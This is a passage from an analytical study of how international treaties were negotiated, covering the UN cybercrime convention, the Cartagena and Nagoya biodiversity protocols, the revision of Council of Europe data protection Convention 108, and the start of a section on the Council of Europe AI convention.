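Supporters had answers to many of the complaints. The Council of Europe's own analysts found the UN convention's police powers, and most of its computer crimes, "more or less identical" to those in the Budapest Convention, and thought the new articles on grooming and intimate images added value. Companies warned that police could force a travelling engineer to reveal how a system works, but the Budapest Convention includes a similar power. Under the UN convention, a state may refuse legal assistance that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Developing countries also valued the practical help the treaty offered. Fiji, which had joined the Budapest Convention two months earlier, called the new treaty an additional tool.

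These answers are strongest when one of the two governments respects human rights, because that government can refuse an abusive request. They do not help a dissident whose own government and host government both want a prosecution. Article 6(2) should rule out such cooperation, but only if someone applies it. Similar wording is riskier in the UN convention than in the Budapest Convention because any state may join the UN convention without a review of its laws. When the committee finished, Access Now's *Oral Statement UN AHC on Cybercrime Reconvened Concluding Session 9 August 2024* (2024) called the safeguards "only a baseline" and urged governments to go further at home.

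The comparison suggests that openness alone does not produce strong safeguards. The Budapest drafters worked in closed meetings and published nothing for three years, yet their safeguards article is slightly stronger than the UN convention's. Outsiders in the UN talks had to persuade member governments, many of which had little interest in limiting their own police.

### Signatures and a dispute over observers

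The General Assembly adopted the convention on December 24, 2024, without a vote. It gained 72 signatories in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States had joined the consensus partly to influence how states would apply the treaty, but by March 2026 it had not said whether it would sign. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* explains that the convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification and stays open for signature until December 31, 2026. It was not yet in force in early 2026. The 40-ratification threshold was a compromise between Russia, which wanted 30, and Mexico, which wanted 60.

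The drafting committee met again in Vienna in January 2026 to write rules of procedure for the conference of the parties, which will review how states carry out the treaty. Tennant (2026) reports that the committee failed because states disagreed over how outside groups could take part, the same question that had divided the Assembly in 2021. The EU, Japan, Colombia and others wanted groups with UN consultative status to attend automatically. Russia, Iran and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted much stricter vetting and no outsiders in the technical working groups. They argued that the process belonged to governments and that observers should not criticize individual states. The United States did not take part in the discussions.

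The new chair, Brazilian ambassador Eduardo Paes Saboia, proposed several compromises. Some would have let observers who passed the vetting attend working groups but not certain state-only meetings. The committee was seeking consensus, but the African Group rejected his final version on the last day.

A Mexican proposal is now the basis for further talks. It would admit observers to the conference and its working groups, but they would have to reapply for every session and could not mention the situation in any particular country. Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum (2026) argue in *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* that this last restriction would remove much of the value of taking part, because police practice and its effects on human rights differ from country to country. In some respects the proposal is stricter than the rules for the UN conventions on organized crime and corruption. Tennant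 blames the exclusion of outsiders from working groups for much of the failure to monitor the organized crime convention.

The next formal session is due in January 2027. The delay also disadvantages Russia, because the committee cannot discuss the protocol on additional crimes until it has finished the rules.

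## The biodiversity protocols of Cartagena and Nagoya

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety regulates trade in living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology. Pest-resistant maize is an example. Talks on the protocol collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 and succeeded in Montreal eleven months later. The states, the draft and the president of the conference were largely the same, but the president ran the meetings differently. Few treaty negotiations come as close to a controlled experiment on procedure, although politics outside the meetings also changed. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, on sharing the benefits from genetic resources, belongs to the same parent convention, but its negotiations ended with a compromise that the host government had prepared in private.

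### The Rio deadline of 1992

Governments adopted the protocols' parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, on May 22, 1992, less than two weeks before the Earth Summit opened in Rio de Janeiro. The draft still contained about 250 brackets when the last meeting began on May 11. Veit Koester, a Danish participant who later chaired the biosafety talks, recalls in the CBD Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* that delegates knew that if they failed, the convention would miss the summit and its whole future would be at risk.

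Genetically modified organisms were among the hardest subjects to negotiate. Malaysia had proposed international safety rules, including a requirement for the importing country's consent, only in November 1991. Six months later the negotiators settled for Article 19(3), which requires the parties to "consider the need for and modalities of" a protocol. Accounts of the final trade differ. Koester writes that Malaysia accepted this wording on condition that the United States agreed to democratic and transparent governance of the convention's funding mechanism. Orsini and Compagnon (2013), in *From logics to procedures*, report that Malaysia made concessions on the funding mechanism to get the article. In both accounts, the deadline led negotiators to trade concessions on unrelated clauses and postpone decisions on the substance of biosafety.

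The postponed biosafety talks began in 1996 with Koester in the chair. The convention's negotiators had worked from a draft by the secretariat and had met for about 80 days. The biosafety delegates worked mainly from governments' proposals, had no text until their third session, and met for about 45 days before the talks were expected to end. They arrived in Cartagena with 30 of the 39 articles unresolved and roughly 500 brackets marking disputed text. They had no summit as a deadline, and Koester suspects that some delegations had instructions to block a consensus.

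### The collapse in Cartagena

The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which reports on UN environmental talks day by day, describes the meeting in its *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999). Delegates from 138 countries split into two working groups, two contact groups and many informal ones. On the fourth day Koester moved every open issue to the "Friends of the Chair", whom the groups of countries had nominated, and on the fifth he issued a chair's text without brackets. Over the weekend an even smaller group of selected countries, the "Friends of the Minister", took over the hardest points. Five versions of the draft circulated during the meeting, and delegates were often unsure which one they were discussing.

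On Monday, February 22, the working group forwarded the chair's text to the conference that was supposed to adopt it. About 50 countries recorded objections. Many disliked the procedure as well as the content, and Mauritius complained that the text had been "thrust down delegates' throats". Koester replied that the talks had been transparent and that the text was a compromise.

Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, now presided. He formed a "Group of 10" spokespersons, each with two advisers:

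- four came from the Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries;
- two came from the Miami Group, made up of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, all of them major grain exporters or their allies in the talks;
- the EU, Central and Eastern Europe, Central America and the Caribbean, and a "Compromise Group" including Japan, Norway and Switzerland had one each.

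By the last night, so many other delegates had come to watch that some had to stand. The EU offered a package of changes to the chair's text, and every group except the Miami Group supported it. Early on Wednesday morning, the conference suspended its work.

Mayr's more open procedure addressed many of the complaints about fairness within two days. Several delegates left the failed meeting praising its transparency. But the Miami Group remained unpersuaded, so transparency and fair representation were not enough for a deal.

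### The Vienna setting

Mayr brought the groups together again in Vienna in September 1999. His summary, the CBD Secretariat's *Informal Consultations on Biosafety Protocol* (1999), lists five negotiating groups, each with one spokesperson and one alternate. The Central American and Caribbean countries had joined the Like-Minded Group. Each group first met alone for two days. Chee Yoke Ling, a campaigner with the Third World Network, explains that this mattered because the Like-Minded Group had no other opportunity to meet, while the EU and the Miami Group often met between sessions. Chee's *The 'Cartagena/Vienna setting'* describes how delegates sat with their groups instead of in alphabetical order, with advisers behind their spokespersons. At the start of each session, the spokespersons drew coloured balls from a bag to decide who spoke first. Mayr asked them to agree on concepts before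 they argued about wording.

Accounts differ on who could watch the negotiations. According to Mayr's summary, environmental groups and companies asked to enter the room and the meeting agreed. Chee remembers an audio link to a room next door. Orsini and Compagnon say the format was closed to everyone except the spokespersons and some silent delegates. Mayr's summary is the earliest of these accounts and probably the best evidence, but in all three, outsiders could at most observe.

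Before the Montreal meeting, Mayr sent governments a paper with suggested wording. In Montreal, contact groups on commodities, scope and trade law were open to all governments and reported to the round table. The spokespersons drew lots using teddy bears because nobody could find coloured balls. Observers and journalists could attend the plenary sessions.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) shows that much of the final bargaining took place in private, although the round table had let everyone hear the arguments. Delegates received a draft with the remaining brackets at 2 a.m. on Friday, January 28, and bilateral talks continued until 5:45. Mayr then consulted the groups informally for most of the day and evening. The closing session began shortly before midnight but stopped almost at once for more consultations, and delegates adopted the protocol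 at 4:50 a.m.

### Grain shipments from draft to draft

The protocol's main instrument is "advance informed agreement". Before the first shipment of a modified organism, the exporter notifies the importing country, which assesses the risk and decides within 270 days whether to admit it. If the importing country does not reply, that does not count as consent. All sides accepted a procedure of this kind for seeds that farmers would plant, but they disagreed about bulk commodities, such as maize and soya shipped for food, animal feed or processing.

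Many developing countries wanted the same procedure for commodities, because grain can spill in transit and grow. Exporters replied that food and feed posed little threat to biodiversity. They also feared the cost and delay of separate approvals.

| Disputed point | Chair's text, February 1999 | EU package, February 1999 | Adopted text, January 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to commodity imports | outside the main procedure, but importers may set similar rules in their own law | the parties' first meeting decides how the main procedure applies | a separate procedure, with import decisions under domestic law |
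| Shipping documents | modified organisms clearly identified | a revised version of the article | commodities labelled as "may contain" modified organisms, with details to follow |
| Existing trade agreements | unaffected, except where using those rights would seriously damage or threaten biodiversity | one preamble paragraph on mutual support | three preamble paragraphs |
| Scientific uncertainty | no bar to prohibiting an import | provision deleted | no bar to a decision on an import, including commodities |

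The separate procedure for commodities began with a concept paper that the Compromise Group offered in Vienna and all the other groups found useful. A small contact group turned it into a list of elements, and another in Montreal turned the list into an article. Under the final Article 11, a country that approves a modified crop for its own market must tell the other parties within 15 days through an online clearing-house. Importing countries may then decide on imports under their own law. Developing countries without such a law can still announce that they will decide on a first import after a risk assessment.

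On the scoring sheet, the rules on consent to commodity imports rise from 5 points to 8. Two of the added points are for wording, because an exporting country "shall" share information, while the 1999 draft only covered what importers "may" do. The third is for scope, because the protocol now has a procedure for the largest part of the trade. Both versions score 1 each for precision, monitoring and institutions, and 2 for limits on opt-outs.

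The 1999 draft of the Cartagena Protocol required shipping documents to identify modified organisms clearly, which would have obliged grain companies to know what was in each cargo. On the last night of negotiations, this requirement was the final obstacle, rather than the better-known disputes over precaution and trade law. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggests this was because governments could interpret compromise wording on principles in their own way, while the cost of identifying grain was immediate. Canada drafted a solution that five of the six Miami Group members supported. Documents would state that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms and that these were not intended for release into the environment. The parties would settle the detailed requirements within two years of the protocol's entry into force.

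An importer learns very little from those words, and an exporter can put them on every cargo without testing any of it. The scoring sheet does not capture this loss of information. The clause looks precise because an inspector can easily check whether a document includes the words.

### The relation to trade law

WTO rules limit the reasons for which a country may restrict imports, and generally require scientific evidence for restrictions based on health or safety. Exporting countries therefore wanted the protocol to include a clause preserving existing trade rights. Importing countries feared that this clause would let trade law override the protocol.

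Article 31 of the 1999 draft protected rights and obligations under existing agreements, except where their exercise "would cause serious damage or threat to biological diversity". Some exporters objected to the exception, and many developing countries wanted to delete the whole article. In Vienna the groups agreed on four general concepts, including that the protocol and other agreements had equal status and that trade and environmental policies should support each other. They added that the agreement on these concepts did not affect their positions on the article.

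In Montreal, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, who chaired the contact group on trade, deleted Article 31 and a related article on non-discrimination. He replaced them with three paragraphs in the preamble, borrowing from a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. All three were still in brackets when the private consultations began on Friday. In the final text, the first paragraph calls for trade and environment agreements to be mutually supportive. The second rules out interpreting the protocol as changing a party's rights and obligations under existing agreements. The third adds that the second is not meant to subordinate the protocol to those agreements.

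Exporters could quote the second paragraph and importers the third, and a preamble creates no duties of its own. This is an almost pure case of constructive ambiguity. It was not only a product of the last night, since the EU had already proposed in Cartagena that the issue be moved to the preamble. In practice, the wording gave importers little protection. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's treatment of modified crops, a WTO panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because the complainants and some other WTO members had not joined it.

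Both exporters and importers made gains in the eleven months between the EU's package of February 1999 and the final text. Exporters gained a lasting separate procedure for commodities, whereas the EU package had left open how the stricter procedure might apply. They also gained the sentence protecting their existing rights. Importers gained on scientific uncertainty, because the EU had offered to delete the provision that let countries act without full proof of harm, but the final text includes it in two operative articles, one of them on commodities. The Miami Group therefore accepted worse terms on one of its main concerns than the EU had offered in February 1999.

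### Monheim's comparison of managed and mismanaged talks

In *The 'power of process'* (2013), Kai Monheim of the London School of Economics studies why talks fail and then succeed, using three pairs of conferences: the two biosafety meetings, the trade conferences in Seattle (1999) and Doha (2001), and the climate conferences in Copenhagen (2009) and Cancún (2010). Monheim argues that organizers can make agreement more or less likely even if states' power and interests stay the same. The evidence includes 62 interviews, mainly with climate and trade negotiators, UN officials and observers, so it is strongest for the climate pair.

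*The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) draws on 55 interviews about the Cartagena and Nagoya protocols. It identifies four features of good management: an open and inclusive process, capable organizers, a president whom delegates trust, and a setting where delegates explain their interests instead of repeating positions.

| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees' view of transparency | 100% found it lacking | 76% found the process transparent |
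| Interviewees' view of inclusion | 97% found the process exclusive | 87% found it inclusive |
| Host government's approach | a compromise text prepared behind the scenes | a promise that there would be no "Mexican text" |
| Final stage | about 30 leaders negotiated, leaving out 90 others | ministers led consultations that any party could join |

At the Copenhagen climate summit, rival teams in the Danish government worked against each other. Denmark's prime minister, who took over as conference president near the end, told the delegates he did not know "your rules". Mexico settled its internal rivalries early and put its foreign minister, an experienced diplomat, in charge. On the last night in Cancún, Bolivia alone opposed the agreement. The foreign minister ruled that there was a consensus anyway, and the other states accepted the ruling. Monheim attributes this partly to her authority,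 which 95% of the interviewees supported. A conference president can thus affect a single state's power to block an agreement, even when the formal rule stays the same.

Monheim considers two rival explanations, interests and power. The interests at stake in climate policy hardly changed in the year between the Copenhagen and Cancún conferences. The United States and the largest emerging economies already supported the compromise in Copenhagen, but the conference did not adopt it. The balance of power was much the same in Cancún, where states reached an agreement. An article from the same research, *The ‘power of process’* (2016), concludes that how the negotiations were managed explains much of the difference. Monheim accepts that even a perfect process cannot make states act against their interests, and process matters most when those interests overlap only narrowly.

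The interview percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the interviewees knew how the conferences had ended and people tend to remember a failed meeting as badly run. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate talks, notes in Global Policy's *Book Review* that Denmark and Mexico used many similar techniques, but delegates interpreted them very differently. She adds that all the successful organizers in Monheim's cases came from developing countries, whose delegates may trust one of their own more readily. If so, political identity could explain some of the success credited to management skill.

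Depledge also thinks that Monheim underrates the effect of the first failure. Cancún mainly formalized a compromise that leaders had reached in Copenhagen, and it had fewer delegates and lower expectations. The choice of cases adds to this difficulty, because if a study selects talks that failed and then succeeded, the second attempt always benefits from work done in the first. A harder test would compare these cases with talks that failed twice under good management or succeeded under bad management.

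### What else changed between 1999 and 2000

Monheim's thesis examines why talks failed and later succeeded "under similar political circumstances". Those circumstances differed more between failure and success in the biosafety talks than in the climate talks.

Shortly before the Montreal talks, the exporters lost the option of refusing a protocol and waiting for a friendlier forum. At the WTO conference in Seattle a few weeks earlier, in late 1999, the United States, Canada and Japan pressed for a working group on biotechnology, which could have moved the subject to a forum governed by trade law. The European Commission was ready to agree, but European environment ministers objected, and the trade ministers of all 15 EU members eventually sided with them. The conference then collapsed amid mass protests. According to Orsini and Compagnon, the push for a working group also united the other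 groups against the Miami Group.

Public opinion had moved too. Mayr writes that consumers and the press took up the subject after the failure in Cartagena. Japan began to label modified foods, the baby food company Gerber stopped using modified ingredients, and the seed company Monsanto shelved its "terminator" seeds. More than 100 journalists came to Montreal, and protesters stood outside day and night. Chee praises the new procedure more warmly than anyone, but still believes public pressure finally pushed the talks to a conclusion.

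The delegates also had a better starting point. The text Koester wrote as chair had angered many of them, but it removed hundreds of brackets and showed which disputes were fundamental. Koester regards the move to a clean draft as a turning point. Three rounds of informal talks then gave governments time to reconsider, which they had not had in the last 48 hours in Cartagena.

The strongest evidence against a purely procedural explanation comes from Cartagena itself. Mayr's Group of 10 already had chosen spokespersons, a fairer balance between groups and many other delegates in the room. Yet it failed in February under the same president who succeeded the following January. In between, the format improved somewhat, but the politics changed a great deal.

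The change in politics best explains why the Miami Group wanted a deal, but the change in procedure probably helped the delegates find one and helped make it acceptable to the others. The groups wrote the new article on commodities through the Vienna process, and no group had proposed its final form in Cartagena. In Montreal, no large bloc rejected the result as unfair, although the last bargaining was private and very fast. In Cartagena, such objections had come from countries that might otherwise have accepted the substance.

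The Miami Group also gave up less than it seemed to by agreeing to the protocol, because adoption alone does not bind any state. None of the group's six members was a party when the protocol entered into force in September 2003. The United States could not have joined, because it had never ratified the parent convention.

### The Nagoya Protocol

When a company develops a drug or a cosmetic from a plant found in another country, the country of origin may want a share of the profits. The 1992 convention recognized this claim in general terms. In 2002 its parties adopted the voluntary Bonn guidelines. Developing countries complained that these did little against "biopiracy", the taking of genetic resources without permission. Later that year the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development called for negotiations on an international regime.

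A coalition of biodiversity-rich developing countries, including Brazil, India and Indonesia, wanted a certificate of origin to accompany genetic resources into the patent system. The countries that supplied the resources could then claim compensation for their use. Countries with large drug industries, particularly Germany and Switzerland, initially preferred voluntary rules. Orsini and Compagnon report that the idea of a certificate gradually brought the coalition, the EU and Canada closer together.

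The draft was still full of brackets marking disputed text when the parties met in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. Working groups could not resolve the main disputes in two weeks. In the last days the Japanese presidency held closed consultations with a few key delegations and then put forward a complete compromise text, which the conference adopted on its final night. Orsini and Compagnon attribute the breakthrough to a deal between the EU and Brazil, which was negotiating for the coalition.

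The adopted text deals with the hardest disputes in several ways:

- **Older collections.** African countries in particular had wanted benefits from material that others had taken before the protocol, some of it in colonial times. The text sets no date from which benefits are due.
- **Derivatives.** Many commercial products use a natural compound from an organism, not its genes. The protocol defines "derivative" in its article on terms, but none of the articles that create duties uses the word.
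- **Checkpoints.** An earlier draft listed places where users would have to disclose the origin of their material, including patent offices. The final text requires "one or more checkpoints" and lets each country choose them.
- **Certificates.** The certificate of origin became an "internationally recognized certificate of compliance". It is a national permit that the supplier country registers with an international clearing-house.
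- **Cases without a clear supplier.** For resources that cross borders, or for which nobody can obtain consent, the parties must consider "the need for and modalities of" a global system for sharing benefits.

Negotiators had used the last formula for biosafety in 1992, also at the end of a long negotiation with a fixed closing date. It leaves a demand open for later discussion without granting it. But the protocol also obliges countries to take measures so that companies and researchers on their territory use foreign genetic resources only with the supplier country's consent, where that country requires it, and on agreed terms. The Bonn guidelines had only recommended such practices.

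The closed consultations took place just before the deadline, so it is hard to tell whether the closed format or the time pressure made the text vague. The disputes over dates and derivatives were years old, and more time or more participants might not have settled them. Nagoya shows that a host can prepare a text privately without wrecking the conference. The Danish text had helped wreck the Copenhagen conference ten months earlier, after it leaked in the first week, while most delegates still expected to write their own. In Nagoya the open talks had visibly run out of time, and leading members of both camps supported the compromise.

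### Closed meetings and deliberation

Orsini and Compagnon use both protocols to defend small meetings of selected delegates. They distinguish bargaining, in which negotiators trade concessions from fixed positions, from arguing, in which they give reasons and may change their minds. Their evidence includes 56 interviews and their own observation of meetings between 2006 and 2009. They found that delegates in full sessions mostly repeat familiar speeches for the audience. In a small room, delegates can speak freely and concede a point, much as the models of closed bargaining predict.

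Only about a dozen people attended at least half of the meetings that led to the Cartagena Protocol. By 2009, nine delegates had attended at least half of the meetings on genetic resources, which led to the Nagoya Protocol. These regular attendees disagreed on much, but they understood the subject and knew what the others could accept. Orsini and Compagnon believe that both agreements depended on the relationships formed through this repeated contact, since economic interests had not changed much.

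The clauses only partly support this. The Vienna paper on commodities seems to have changed what the groups thought possible, but the "may contain" label and the deal between the EU and Brazil look more like ordinary bargains. Persuading a negotiator also does not guarantee persuading a government. Canada's delegation proposed the label, then tried to oppose it after realizing that it went further than ministers at home would accept.

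Orsini and Compagnon acknowledge that the procedure made the negotiations less fair. Small groups left out some developing countries, and the technical detail and lack of sleep excluded others who were formally present. Chee adds that the contact groups in Montreal had no interpreters, so delegates who did not speak English had to negotiate over an English draft. The Like-Minded Group, with more than 100 members, sometimes had to meet without microphones and shout across the hall.

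Chee cites the same negotiation as a model of openness, although it was neither fully open nor fully closed. The "Friends of the Minister" in Cartagena and the spokespersons in Vienna were both small groups of selected delegates. In Cartagena the organizers invited a few countries, and the others had little idea what was happening. In Vienna each bloc chose who would speak for it, and its other members could listen and give instructions. A small group could therefore do the talking while the rest of the conference followed the discussion.

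## The data protection convention of 1981 and its revision of 2018

A small group also did most of the work on Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on personal data, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in January 1981. The revision took almost nine years. The draft passed from a committee full of data protection specialists to government negotiators and then to diplomats meeting in private. The rules on national security and on checking parties' compliance grew weaker along the way, but the final text is still stronger than the 1981 convention.

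### The experts of the 1970s

The Council of Europe's ministers adopted voluntary resolutions on computer files for the private sector in 1973 and for the public sector in 1974. Seven member states passed general data protection laws within the next five years. Governments then worried that companies would move their files to "data havens" with weaker laws, and some began to require a licence for exporting data.

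The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) describes two models for a treaty. Under the first, a country would forbid the processing of data about another country's residents if the law of the residents' country banned it. The experts rejected this model because people's rights would depend on where they lived. They preferred the second, a "common core" of principles for everyone.

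In 1976 the ministers told a committee of government experts to write the convention. The full committee met only four times before May 1979. Between those meetings, experts from ten Western European countries worked out the general approach and the details, and a second committee finished the text in April 1980. Australia, Canada, Japan, the United States and Finland sent observers, as did the European Communities, the Hague Conference on Private International Law and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich market economies. The report lists no companies or campaign groups among the observers.

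The OECD was writing voluntary privacy guidelines at the same time, and the ministers had asked for close collaboration with it. The effect of this collaboration on particular clauses is hard to trace. The rules on data quality are largely identical to those in the earlier resolutions, so the OECD was not their main source. The collaboration may have encouraged the drafters to look beyond Europe. They left "European" out of the title so that other states would feel free to join, and stressed that the convention should not become a trade barrier. But the OECD guidelines, adopted in September 1980, also let the four non-European observers endorse similar principles without a treaty, and none of the four had joined the convention by 2018.

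The convention obliges each party to put the common core into its own law:

- Organizations must obtain data fairly, store them for specified purposes, and keep them accurate and secure.
- Data on race, political opinions, religion, health, sexual life and criminal convictions need extra safeguards.
- People can find out whether a file on them exists, see what it contains, have errors corrected and seek a remedy if they are refused.
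- A party may not block transfers to another party solely to protect privacy, with limited exceptions.

A party could depart from many of these rules to protect state security, public safety, its monetary interests or the rights of others, or to suppress crime. The exception had to have a basis in law and be necessary "in a democratic society", a test from the European Convention on Human Rights. A party could also exclude whole categories of files by declaration if its own data protection law did not cover them. The convention did not require parties to have a national data protection authority. That duty arose only under an additional protocol of 2001. A consultative committee of the parties could give advice but had no power to evaluate them.

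### Three stages of revision

The consultative committee made the revision its first priority in September 2009. On January 28, 2011, the Council of Europe opened a public consultation, which drew replies from Europe, North America, Africa and Australia. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, was satisfied with the early drafts. Its *Modernisation of CoE Convention 108* (2012) reported that the committee had taken most of the network's earlier comments into account.

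| Stage | Who decided | Outsiders in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Consultative committee, 2009–2012 | representatives of the parties, many from data protection authorities | the United States, EU bodies, the OECD, the Internet Society, the International Chamber of Commerce and a European human rights association |
| Intergovernmental committee, 2013–2016 | government delegations | EU bodies, states from four continents, the UN's privacy rapporteur, Interpol, the Red Cross, the International Chamber of Commerce and two campaign groups |
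| Committee of Ministers, 2016–2018 | diplomats of the member states | no companies or campaign groups |

The entries for the first two stages come from the attendance lists in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2012) and *Abridged Report* (2016). The lists also show a change in who represented governments. In November 2012, more than half of the 39 national delegations included someone from a data protection authority. In June 2016, fewer than half of the 43 did. Russia, which had joined the convention in 2013, sent seven people, two of them from its Federal Security Service.

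Observers could also contribute in writing. One of the two campaign groups could not attend the December 2014 meeting, so it sent its comments in the Australian Privacy Foundation's *Submission to the Ad Hoc Committee on Data Protection* (2014).

The Council of Europe (2014) had recorded in April that the December meeting was expected to be the intergovernmental committee's "third and last", but the committee needed a fourth 18 months later. The ministers' diplomats then spent almost two more years on the text before the ministers adopted it on May 18, 2018.

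### Who held up agreement

The 2016 meeting report names only Russia as holding out. Russia took a "special position" on three provisions, one on the convention's scope and two on exceptions. The new scope clause covered all data processing under a party's jurisdiction and removed the right to exclude categories of files by declaration. In a statement attached to the Council of Europe's *Draft explanatory report*, Russia insisted that approving the commentary did not settle the substance of the disputed articles.

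Russia also objected to the voting rule for the new committee of the parties. The draft gave the EU one vote for each of its member states in the convention. Russia called this "clearly unbalanced", particularly because the committee was gaining new powers. The complaint had some merit, because the EU could have won any simple majority vote alone. According to EU Monitor, 51 states were parties in 2018, including all 28 EU members.

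The final rules, in the Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018), keep the EU's block of votes but require a four-fifths majority for the committee's main decisions. If all 51 parties had voted, the EU would have needed the support of 13 other states. Once the EU joins, a finding that a party is not complying will also need a majority of the states outside the EU. These rules keep the EU from outvoting Russia and other non-members, but 11 states could also have blocked criticism of any party.

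The ministers could have adopted the protocol by a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not veto its adoption. Russia's leverage came from ratification, because under the 1981 convention an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

Other states also caused delay. The 2016 report mentions remaining objections to the article on data flows between parties, without naming the objectors. At the same meeting, delegations lifted reservations on four provisions, including those on consent and on how long organizations may keep data. The report does not name these delegations either, but the timing suggests they were EU members. The EU had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seven weeks earlier, and its members had good reason not to commit to a treaty before they knew what their own law would require.

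### National security and evaluation from draft to draft

| Point | Convention, 1981 | Consultative committee, 2012 | Final text, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding categories of files | possible by declaration | not possible | not possible |
| Test for an exception | based in law and necessary in a democratic society | the same | also proportionate, and respecting the essence of rights |
| Rules open to a security exception | data quality, sensitive data, individuals' rights | data quality, breach notices, transparency, individuals' rights | as in 2012, plus evaluation of the party, checks on data exports and most powers of the national authority |
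| Evaluation of parties | none | periodic review, and the committee decides on measures | review, and the committee recommends measures |

The specialists' proposals of 2012 would have let a national data protection authority investigate a security service and penalize it. In June 2016, the intergovernmental committee added a paragraph allowing exceptions from most of the authority's powers for national security and defence, provided that the exceptions were necessary and proportionate and that an independent body still supervised the work. Many countries have a specialized body oversee their intelligence agencies, so this change is a smaller retreat than it may seem. Under the 1981 rules, a state could sometimes exclude these agencies' files altogether.

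The second change is harder to defend. The June 2016 paragraph did not affect each state's duty to let the committee of the parties evaluate it. The final version lets a party exempt its security and defence work from that evaluation as well. It also specifies that the independent supervision takes place under the party's own law. Both additions date from the two years when the ministers' diplomats handled the text without campaign groups present. The published texts do not show who asked for them. But campaigners were present when the security paragraph first appeared in June 2016, and this did not prevent governments from accepting the exception that was then extended in private.

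On the scoring sheet, the 1981 convention gets 5 points out of 12 and the 2012 proposals get 9. The gain comes from scope (1 point), monitoring (2) and institutions (1). The final 2018 text scores 8 for ordinary data, because the committee can only recommend measures. It scores 6 for security and defence, where a party can avoid outside monitoring.

Governments also weakened some rules unrelated to security. The 2012 proposals limited data to "the minimum necessary" for their purpose, while the final text requires only that data be "not excessive". A company that wants to override a person's objection needs "legitimate grounds" instead of "compelling legitimate grounds". The list of public interests that justify an exception now ends with "other essential objectives of general public interest", which could cover a great deal. But governments also tightened the test for exceptions and required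 additional safeguards for sensitive data. Overall, the text became weaker after 2012, though most of what the specialists had added to the 1981 convention survived.

### How much EU law decided

The EU was revising its own data protection law in the same years and may have settled most of the convention's content before the negotiators in Strasbourg did. In November 2012 the European Commission (2012) asked for authority to negotiate for the whole EU, promising that the convention would reflect the EU's internal rules. For the meeting of April 2014 it drew up a common position on each article, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Negotiations on the modernisation of the Council of Europe Convention* (2014).

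That paper shows EU governments settling small differences before they met the other delegations. The Czech Republic preferred the word "territory" to "jurisdiction" in the first article, while Spain considered "jurisdiction" essential. The EU classified the paper and released it only in November 2019. Observers in Strasbourg could therefore watch the negotiation but not see how more than half of the delegations had reached their positions.

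The wording is further evidence of EU influence. In June 2016 the intergovernmental committee replaced a phrase about "historical, statistical and scientific purposes" with the GDPR's longer wording, almost word for word. The stricter test for exceptions also matches the GDPR, including the requirement to respect "the essence of the fundamental rights and freedoms". EU members needed a treaty that fitted their own law, as they did later with the data protection article of the cybercrime protocol.

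The convention had earlier influenced EU law. In the 1970s the European Commission waited for Convention 108 before deciding whether to act, and the EU's first data protection directive, of 1995, was meant to "give substance to and amplify" the convention's principles. The later revisions of the convention and of EU law were prepared in parallel. The consultative committee's leadership circulated proposals on January 18, 2012, a week before the European Commission published its draft of the GDPR, but the two groups were in close contact, so the earlier date does not show that the Commission followed the committee.

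EU law also does not explain the main losses from the specialists' proposals. The GDPR kept the strict wording on necessary data and on "compelling" grounds that the convention dropped. Governments weakened the proposals most on national security, which lies outside EU law, and on the committee in which states evaluate one another, which has no equivalent in the GDPR.

### Ratification

The 1981 convention needed only five ratifications to enter into force. Its revision, the Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018), needed ratification by every party to the convention or, from October 2023, by at least 38 of them. By June 2026 the protocol had 46 signatures and 34 ratifications, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no new ratification for September,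 October or November.

The consultative committee had proposed a different rule in 2012. The protocol would have entered into force automatically about two years after opening for signature, unless a party objected. Governments would have been bound without having to act, but a single objection could have blocked the protocol until the objecting state ratified it. The final rule removed that veto, but it requires each government to act before it is bound.

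If governments weakened the text to attract more participants, they have gained little from it so far. Russia signed in October 2018 and has not ratified. Fewer states might have signed the 2012 version, but the missing ratifications probably reflect a lack of urgency more than objections to the content. The old convention remains in force, and EU members must apply the GDPR whether they ratify or not. If the threshold had been five ratifications, even a stronger text could have taken effect years ago among the states that wanted it, though this would have split the parties into two groups with different duties.

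The approach of October 2023 may have sped up ratification. The Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists nine ratifications between April and November of that year, but only three since: Greece and Monaco in March 2025 and Moldova in May 2026. At that pace, the four ratifications still missing would take more than three years.

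## The Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with those three values, from design to decommissioning. Campaign groups and companies helped to prepare the treaty, but governments then moved the drafting into a group that only potential parties could attend. The treaty lets each party choose whether to apply the main rules to most private companies, and it exempts national security. The evidence that closed drafting caused these two gaps, as critics claim, is weaker than it looks, but there is better evidence that it shaped some lesser-known clauses.

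### A disputed decision

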